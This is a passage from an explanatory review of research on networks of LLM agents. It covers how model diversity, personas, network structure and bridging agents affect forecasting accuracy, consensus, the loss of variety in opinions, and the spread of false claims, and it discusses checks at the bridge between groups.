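Li and colleagues then tested the idea with InfoDelphi, a system in which three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast real events. Each question came with up to 20 documents. All three agents read the more relevant half, and the software divided the rest among them. After a first forecast, the agents exchanged their arguments and cited documents, but not their probabilities, and then forecast again.

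On 250 questions from a prediction market, the system had a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.165 (lower is better). When every agent read every document and the agents also exchanged probabilities, the score was 0.182, slightly worse than the 0.178 from always forecasting the average rate of "yes" outcomes. After one round of discussion, these agents' disagreement had fallen by about three quarters, and their errors were almost perfectly correlated.

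In one example, agents with identical documents all relied on the same misleading one and scored 0.46. When some of the documents were divided among them, one agent formed a different view and persuaded the others, and they scored 0.07. Different contexts can therefore sometimes correct a shared misreading as well as supply missing facts.

However, dividing the documents may not explain all of the improvement. When every agent read all the documents but they exchanged only arguments and documents, the score on the same questions was also 0.165, so hiding the probabilities was enough on that set. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents as well improved the score from 0.243 to 0.221.

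Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied both the models and the information. Models in groups of three forecast 202 questions, saw each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these. The table shows the change in log loss, a measure of forecasting error, after the exchange.

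| Group | All had the same information | Each had different information |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models | −0.020 | −0.022 |
| Three copies of one model | +0.020 | +0.008 |

This is only weak evidence that different models matter and different information does not. Agents that had all of the information forecast no better than agents that had none, so the groups had nothing to gain by pooling it. The evidence for different models rests on the −0.020, the only statistically significant result, which would not have been significant after a correction for running four tests.

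### Personas and fine-tuned models

If the groups have the same documents, a developer can try to make the agents different. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to do this in 2,560 runs of the simulator CoevolveSim. In each run, 48 agents judged whether a statement such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma" was correct, incorrect or neither. They then had ten rounds to revise their answers after seeing how many neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure.

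The researchers tested four populations:

- copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the same role
- copies of the same model with random personas, such as chemist or storyteller
- a mixture of that model and 14 fine-tuned relatives, with random personas
- the same mixture, with personas that matched each model's training

Consensus here means the share of agents that give the most common answer. The identical copies agreed completely from the start. Personas made the agents' beliefs move about twice as much per round, but about half of that movement cancelled out, and consensus rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points. In the mixture with random personas, consensus started at an average of 70 percent and rose by 17 to 19 points. Matching the personas to the models' training made no detectable difference.

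Part of the contrast comes from how much the populations agreed at the start. In 65 percent of the runs with personas alone, all agents agreed before the first exchange, so consensus could not rise. The mixed populations had more room to improve but still ended with less agreement. Initial agreement may be the more useful result for judging a bridge, because copies with different personas often have no disagreement to resolve, while fine-tuned models do, even when they all descend from Llama 3.

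Half of the runs used random networks, in which every pair of agents was equally likely to be linked, and half used small worlds. Mixing the models raised consensus more in the random networks, but the difference was only 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 for the effect of adding fine-tuned models. The difference between network types may partly reflect the number of links, since agents averaged 12 to 16 links in half of the random networks and eight in half of the small worlds. Savcisens and colleagues did not add or remove individual bridges.

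They also measured agreement rather than accuracy. Terbutaline is an asthma drug, but the model fine-tuned on clinical texts rejected that statement before any discussion, as did most of the other models. Different training does not guarantee that any agent in the network has the right answer.

### When model families ignore each other

Agents running unrelated models may have more to tell each other but be less responsive to each other. Saab and Abdallah studied this with a naming game for ten agents and ten made-up words. Agents needed to remember past meetings to reach agreement, and none of 45 single-model populations without that memory ended in agreement.

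When agents had memory, bridging between camps often led to agreement. In populations that mixed Yi, TinyLlama and two Qwen models, 14 of 18 runs ended in agreement when the software paired agents from different camps, compared with 21 of 126 when it paired similar agents. Random pairing also did much better than pairing similar agents, even with the same number of conversations, so the network did not need specially chosen bridges.

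But some combinations of models failed to reach lasting agreement however the software paired the agents. A population of large, medium and small Qwen models reached lasting agreement in every run where the software did not pair agents by similarity. When two Yi agents replaced two of the small Qwen agents, none of the 12 runs under the same condition ended in lasting agreement. Populations made up only of Yi agents agreed reliably, so the failures were not simply due to Yi being bad at the game.

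In another mixed population, most runs ended with eight agents using one word and the two Yi agents using another. Under each pairing method, the Yi agents saw a different word from a non-Yi partner about a thousand times, but adopted it in the next round only 1.5 to 3 percent of the time. The other agents adopted Yi's word 0.4 to 5.7 percent of the time. More bridges would hardly have helped, because the agents already saw the other group's word and rarely adopted it.

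These models were small, and the words they chose had no right answer. An agent that ignores a partner's word might also still accept a forwarded e-mail. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in discussions, where groups that mixed models took longer to agree than groups running one model, and some models had much more influence than others.

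### Putting a different model on the bridge

A developer might run only the bridging agents on another model, which in the pallet example would capture part of the benefit. The average of all ten estimates has an error variance of 0.915 if every agent uses the same model. This falls to 0.859 if only A5 uses the second model, to 0.815 if A5 and B1 both do, and to 0.758 if all of group B does.

These figures assume that the two models are equally accurate. If the second model's typical error is about a fifth larger, running group B on it and averaging everyone equally is no better than using the first model throughout. Accuracy mattered far more than diversity in Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixtures of five models. A team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error of its members working alone, but only −0.10 with how correlated the members' errors were with one another.

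Other experiments also found that mixing models helps in some cases and not in others. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that teams of ten agents, split evenly between two models, did worse than a team running only the better model in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents got 33.7 percent right after debating, while an all-Qwen team got 58.8 percent. Llama and Ministral were an exception. Their mixed team got 62.0 percent, while neither model's own team got more than 39.3 percent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that pooling votes from several small models clearly beat the best single model, but that letting the models debate first generally added nothing over using the same budget to collect more votes.

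A developer who wants diversity should choose a model by how its errors differ from the other agents' errors, not by which company made it. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), switching one agent to a different model made the agents' failures significantly less correlated in all six comparisons. Using a model from another company gave no consistent further benefit, although the test included only one model from the same company and one from another.

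The right model for A5 also depends on its job. If A5 only forwards e-mails, it needs to select and copy them reliably, and a weaker model could omit or miscopy any of them. If it checks group A's conclusions before they reach group B, it helps if its model makes different errors from group A's. A developer can also separate the two jobs by having A5 forward the documents and an agent on another model read them independently.

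A model may reject a correct answer because it comes from a different model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers that all chose the same wrong option. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time without labels, and 6.9 percent of the time when labels said the peers belonged to another model family. This resistance would protect group B from the other side's errors, but it did not come from checking the answer. Meaningless labels, a blue group and a green group, had an even larger effect.

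In the result most relevant to A5, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7 percent of the time. Adding one peer from the other group who gave the correct answer raised this to 21.4 percent, averaged over labels for colour, model family, and human or AI. So if B1 sees A5 as an outsider, and B1's four neighbours in group B wrongly say Monday, a correct message from A5 could make B1 more likely to say Monday too. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the effects of group labels. Peers in the experiment gave only their answers, so forwarding a document might work better.

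Labels can also divide a group that has no factual disagreement. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families to choose a leader or agree on whom to exclude. When agents could see one another's model family, they formed factions along those lines, which did not happen without labels. Their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent, and they used 55 percent more tokens on average. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the real models.

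The researchers therefore recommend hiding the model's name from other agents while letting the orchestrator keep a record of it. A developer can easily do this for A5, but it won't solve every problem, since the Yi agents ignored their partners even though Saab and Abdallah's prompts did not name any models. Before connecting two models with a bridge, a developer can send B1 a set of true and false messages from A5, with and without the supporting documents, and count how many of each it accepts.

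## When faster agreement means agreeing on an error

A bridge speeds up agreement on a false claim as much as on a true one. Faster agreement can also do harm when no agent has made a mistake, because early news of a decent answer may lead agents to stop looking for a better one.

### Why slow networks might do better

Suppose both groups are looking for a cheap shipping route. Group A finds one for 900 euros in round 2, and group B would find one for 700 euros in round 6 on its own. If the bridging agent tells group B about the 900-euro route in round 3 and group B adopts it, neither group finds the 700-euro route. If the groups have no contact, group B finds the 700-euro route but group A never hears about it.

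David Lazer and Allan Friedman made this argument in 2007 with a simulation of people who either copied others or tried their own changes. On hard problems, many solutions are dead ends, because no small change improves them even though a better solution exists elsewhere. When everyone was linked to everyone, the first good solutions spread quickly and the search soon ended. When people were linked only to near neighbours, in a lattice, more solutions survived and the group did better in the long run.

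In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested this on people in 256 web experiments and found the opposite. Groups of 16 searched a map with hidden payoffs for 15 rounds. In each round, everyone picked a point and then saw what their three neighbours had picked and earned. The eight networks all had the same number of links, but the average distance between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups with shorter average distances earned more, even on maps that should have favoured networks that spread information slowly. One explanation is that people copied only partly and imprecisely, which preserved some variety even when information spread quickly.

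Both results can be right. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced each by changing how members of a simulated group learn from one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members adopt the solution that most others propose, and slower networks do better when members copy whoever is doing best. Copying the best performer presumably makes a group converge so fast that only a slow network gives it time to search.

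A later experiment with people fits this account. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data-science competitions in which participants adopted only solutions better than their own. The slower networks did better every time, on both the best solution found and the average. Whether a bridge helps a search therefore depends on how the agents copy each other, which has to be measured for language models.

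### Sixteen agents on one map

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the map experiment with 16 copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They ran 480 games per type of agent, using the same eight networks and 60 new maps at three difficulty levels.

Before any messages were sent, agents chose to start at the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so 16 agents learned no more from their first move than one could have. The researchers therefore tested a second version that added one sentence to the first prompt, telling each agent to choose its starting point at random.

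| | Standard prompt | Random start | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost per extra step of average distance | 0.4 (not significant) | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Choices close to a neighbour's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 54% |
| Correlation between copying and earning more | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Average distance between choices in the last round | 2 to 3 cells | 2 to 3 cells | 10 cells |

The human figures come from the original experiment, which used different maps, so the points in the first row are not directly comparable.

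Shorter paths helped only the agents that started in different places. Even for those agents, the gap between the fastest and slowest networks was about 2.3 points out of 100, while the extra sentence made a difference of 9.4 points. The default agents shared a starting point, which is another effect of a shared base model, so a link between two of them carried little new information in the first rounds.

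Short paths also helped only with speed. They raised the average payoff over all 15 rounds, which is higher when agents reach a good spot early, but the advantage was gone by the last round. By then the agents had gathered in one small area in every network, and it was often the wrong one. Groups with the standard prompt came within a point of the maximum in only 25 to 54 percent of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 62 to 76 percent for groups with a random start. A standard search algorithm with the same information came that close in 91 to 99 percent.

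The agents copied more than people did, but their copying depended less on success. They often moved to where their neighbours were even when those neighbours weren't doing well. This behaviour doesn't closely match either of the two copying rules in Barkoczi and Galesic's account, and slow networks didn't help on the harder maps either. Giving the agents different starting points preserves more variety than removing a bridge, which won't preserve much if agents gather this quickly in any network.

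### What the same agents do alone

A connected group can lose variety because its agents influence each other, or because they change their answers without hearing from anyone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* by pairing every group run with a run of the same agents alone.

Each group had 25 agents running on one of three small open models. They played people such as a nurse, an accountant or a factory worker and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. Twelve agents started on each side of the issue and one started neutral. Thirteen were also told that, like humans, they were more likely to believe what supported their views. In each round, an agent reread its own last statement and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one. In the solo runs, each agent began with the same first statement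 but afterwards reread only its own.

A separate model rated every statement from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and the researchers measured variety as the variance of these ratings. This variance averaged 0.573 in the first round.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Variance after ten rounds | Fall in variance | Share of the fall that also happens alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (solo) | 0 | 0.324 | 0.249 | – |
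| Small world | 6 | 0.165 | 0.408 | 61% |
| Two loosely linked groups | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 0.476 | 52% |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 0.498 | 50% |

Groups ended with less variety than the matching solo runs in 98 of 108 comparisons, so conversation did reduce variety. But the solo agents also lost 44 percent of their variance on average. Without the solo runs, a researcher would have estimated the network's effect to be at least twice its actual size.

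Almost all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. The models may have drifted towards their own leanings, but the prompt may be part of the cause, since only the first round's prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the assigned view. Cutting links would fix neither problem. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and credit the bridge when agents with a correct leaning would have moved towards the truth on their own.

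In groups, the average strength of opinion rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while in the solo runs it fell to 0.60. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side. Compromise therefore does not explain the extra loss in groups. If the agents had averaged their views, as in the DeGroot model, two equal sides would have ended near neutral.

The differences between networks are harder to interpret. The only clear one was between full connection and the small world, but fully connected agents also had four times as many neighbours, which could explain it. The two-group network is the closest to a bridged one, but by design it has about 17 links between the groups instead of one. Both groups contained supporters and opponents from the start, and after ten rounds their average views differed by only 0.12. Only one run in 36 ended with a clear split between them. Fadel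 and colleagues did not test the groups without those links, so we can't tell whether the links brought them together or whether each would have moved to the same side anyway.

None of the four topics has a correct answer, so the experiment measures the loss of variety rather than how often agents agree on something false. Losing variety makes agents less useful as checks on one another.

### Two groups and one bridge in six games

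*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports 1,080 runs of six games and finds little evidence that dividing agents into groups keeps a bad habit within one group. A developer might try such a division if conversation makes agents conform.

Ten identical agents running on Qwen2.5-7B played each game for 20 rounds. They could not send messages. By default, each agent was given its own history and a summary of the previous round's result, such as whether the group's total had been too high. The researchers then added one-way links that let an agent see what specific other agents had done.

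In three of the games, what is good for one agent is mostly good for all. The agents try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target, to hunt a stag that they can catch only if everyone joins in, or to find out whether an untested option pays more than a safe one. In the other three, self-interest conflicts with the common good:

- In the public-goods game, each agent can put up to 20 tokens into a pool, which the game multiplies by five and divides equally. A token is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the agent that gives it up.
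- In the threshold game, contributions pay nothing until the total reaches a hidden level, after which everyone earns a reward in every round.
- In the bar game, going out pays well unless at least seven of the ten agents go.

Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 one-way links each. One had well-connected hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, and one mixed the agents thoroughly. In the fourth, a single bridge joined two groups. By the paper's measurements, this is the ten-agent network with one link inside a group removed.

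The table gives the group's total payoff in the three conflict games, with later rounds counting slightly less.

| Game | Agents see nobody | Hubs, 40 links | Two groups and a bridge, 40 links | Everyone sees everyone, 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 9,299 | 8,870 | 6,189 | 5,514 |
| Threshold | 3,628 | 3,567 | 3,110 | 2,793 |
| Bar | 192 | 163 | 110 | 125 |

With 40 links, two groups joined by a bridge did worst in three of the six games, earning 13 to 33 percent less than the network with hubs. In the other three, the differences between networks were below 2 percent in one game and not statistically significant in two.

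Isolating individual agents protected them in the public-goods and threshold games, where agents did best when they saw nobody. In the bar game, agents did about as well with 25 randomly placed links as with none (196 against 192), and only larger numbers of links did harm. Dividing the agents into two close groups did not protect them in any of the three games. Each agent still saw nearly everyone in its own group, and in the public-goods game agents mostly copied low contributions. The researchers suggest that each group got stuck in a bad habit while the single bridge let in too little of what the other group was doing. That is plausible, but the ten-agent networks differed in several ways at once, and no run left the two groups without a bridge. The results therefore show that a narrow bridge is a poor way to connect agents with conflicting interests, but they don't show whether removing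 it would have helped or hurt the groups.

A low contribution also differs from a false belief because it benefits the agent that makes it, whereas B1 gains nothing from believing the wrong delivery date. The comparison with facts is closest when every agent is inclined to accept the same error, for example because they all run on a model that is prone to it. Agents in a group with many internal links can then confirm the error to one another, and a single dissenting report over the bridge may not be enough to correct it.

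### Errors that start with central agents

Errors also travel further from some positions than from others. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studied this in networks that agents partly built themselves. Software proposed pairs of agents, favouring types that were already prominent. One agent in each pair then tried to persuade the other to connect, and the other decided how many tokens and rounds of conversation to allow.

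Once a network had formed, the researchers fixed its links and tracked true and false claims through five rounds of messages, over 50 questions. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often didn't spread beyond it. True evidence also spread better from the centre. The direction of the effect is believable, since committed agents also overturned a convention most easily from the best-connected positions, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives no figures comparing central and peripheral agents, and the caption of the relevant graph describes a different comparison from the one in the text.

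Agents did not always give the central positions to the most reliable among them. In populations where one type of agent was told to explain and the other to verify, the explainers became more influential, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. An agent whose job is to catch errors may therefore have little influence in a network that forms its own links.

As in the experiment with committed agents, a central agent here is one that communicates a lot, not one that connects groups. In the ten-agent network, though, both an error that starts with A1 and its correction can reach group B only through A5. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly says that well-connected agents pass on reliable and unreliable information alike, and that an error can look like a consensus once enough agents have repeated it.

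Failures in working systems often happen this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a common pattern: one agent forms a false belief and sends it to another, and one of them acts on it. In one collection of failures, a fabricated fact typically took five steps to cause a visible problem, while a misread observation took 8.5. Only ten cases were misreadings, but if the difference is real, an error from a misread e-mail has more time to spread through a bridging agent before anyone notices.

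### What a check at the bridge can catch

A bridging agent passes on true and false claims alike unless something checks them. Suppose B1 rereads every e-mail that A5 forwards and rejects A5's reading whenever its own differs. Each misreads 10 percent of e-mails, and when both misread the same one, they make the same mistake. The table shows what happens to 1,000 readings under the formula for correlated errors.

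| Error correlation | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 837 | 37 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 891 | 91 | 9 | 9 |

The check misses most errors when the correlation is high. B1 also rejects as many correct readings as wrong ones at every correlation (last two columns), because when two equally accurate agents disagree, either is equally likely to be wrong. Disagreement is a good reason to look for a second document, such as the order confirmation, but not to discard the message.

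Discarding a correct message does more harm at a bridge than elsewhere, since group B may have no other way to get it. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, simulated a similar problem with 240 simple learning agents (not language models) in loosely connected communities. An imperfect filter punished posts it classified as dangerous. When it wrongly flagged more harmless and useful posts, the network's total usefulness changed by less than 1%, but a measure of harm at the bridges more than doubled. This shows that an average over all agents can hide errors at bridges, though it doesn't prove that those errors do more damage, because the measure gives them extra weight by design. A developer who puts a filter on A5 should count the true messages it blocks there, separately from its overall accuracy.

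### Sources, first answers and pauses

A claim is easier to check if its source comes with it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies chains in which a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer each see only the previous agent's text. If the researcher puts a company's costs at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the analyst may use that figure to calculate a profit margin, and the reviewer then has no way to recognise the error. Without any check, 60.7 percent of false claims survived to the end of the chain. A check at the end lowered this only to 58.4 percent, because the information needed to check the claims was gone.

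The paper concludes that claims should be checked as they pass between agents, before the agents rewrite them. Its figures are stronger evidence against late checks than for any particular alternative. The best direct evidence for sending sources is still the hidden-profile experiment in which agents that forwarded facts word for word did much better than agents that debated. But both agents may misread a source even when it arrives intact, for example if it contains a date written as "03/04".

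Another common proposal is to have agents answer before they read one another's statements. Fadel and colleagues recommend this because by the second round, the first in which agents saw other statements, groups had already lost 62 to 69 percent of the variance they would eventually lose. Their solo runs weaken this argument. Between the first and second rounds, variance fell by 0.258 for solo agents, while the group figures imply a fall of only about 0.28 to 0.32. Agents therefore lost at least four fifths as much variance without reading anything, and most of the effect of conversation came later.

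The advice is still good, for simpler reasons. First answers were the most varied, and collecting them takes almost no extra work. A developer can also use them to see how much the agents agreed before the bridge passed on any information. But collecting first answers does not make copies of one model independent. If sixteen agents answer alone but all start at the centre of a map, answering alone has not helped them. The random-start instruction worked because it made their first choices different, but it suits a search better than a factual question, where a random first answer is usually wrong.

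Prompts that tell agents to resist the group have a weaker effect. Fadel and colleagues tried three:

- Agents wrote a private answer as well as a public one, with instructions to lean on their own view.
- Agents saw arguments grouped by side and without names, answered twice with the order reversed, and changed their view only if both answers moved the same way. Agents that stopped changing also heard from a devil's advocate.
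- Agents had to begin with an observation from their own role, such as a nurse's, and reason from it.

Each kept more variety than the standard prompt in 65 to 84 of 108 runs. The second did best, and it was the only one whose benefit had not shrunk by the tenth round. None of them prevented the loss of variety. They mostly added about one round before half the variance was gone, so they are useful mainly in short discussions.

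A developer can also reduce the influence of unreliable central agents. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy weakened the connections from explainers to verifiers, the share of correct answers rose modestly. The same change made answers worse in networks where the central agents were the more reliable ones, so a developer needs to know which agents to trust before making it. The same is true of widening agents' attention, which helped most when the dominant source was wrong.

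In the shipping example, the ideal bridge would open only after group B had found its own route. Some evidence from people supports such pauses. He, Kuhlman and Deng cite a 2018 study in which groups that communicated intermittently could do better than groups in constant contact, because the breaks restored independent search. The evidence from agents is less encouraging. Ilami and Heydari also compared early and late access to others' actions, keeping the total amount the same, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. But they had only 12 runs per condition, and their agents exchanged no facts. A direct test would have both groups record their answers, then open the link from A5 to B1 at different times and compare how many agents end up with the correct answer.
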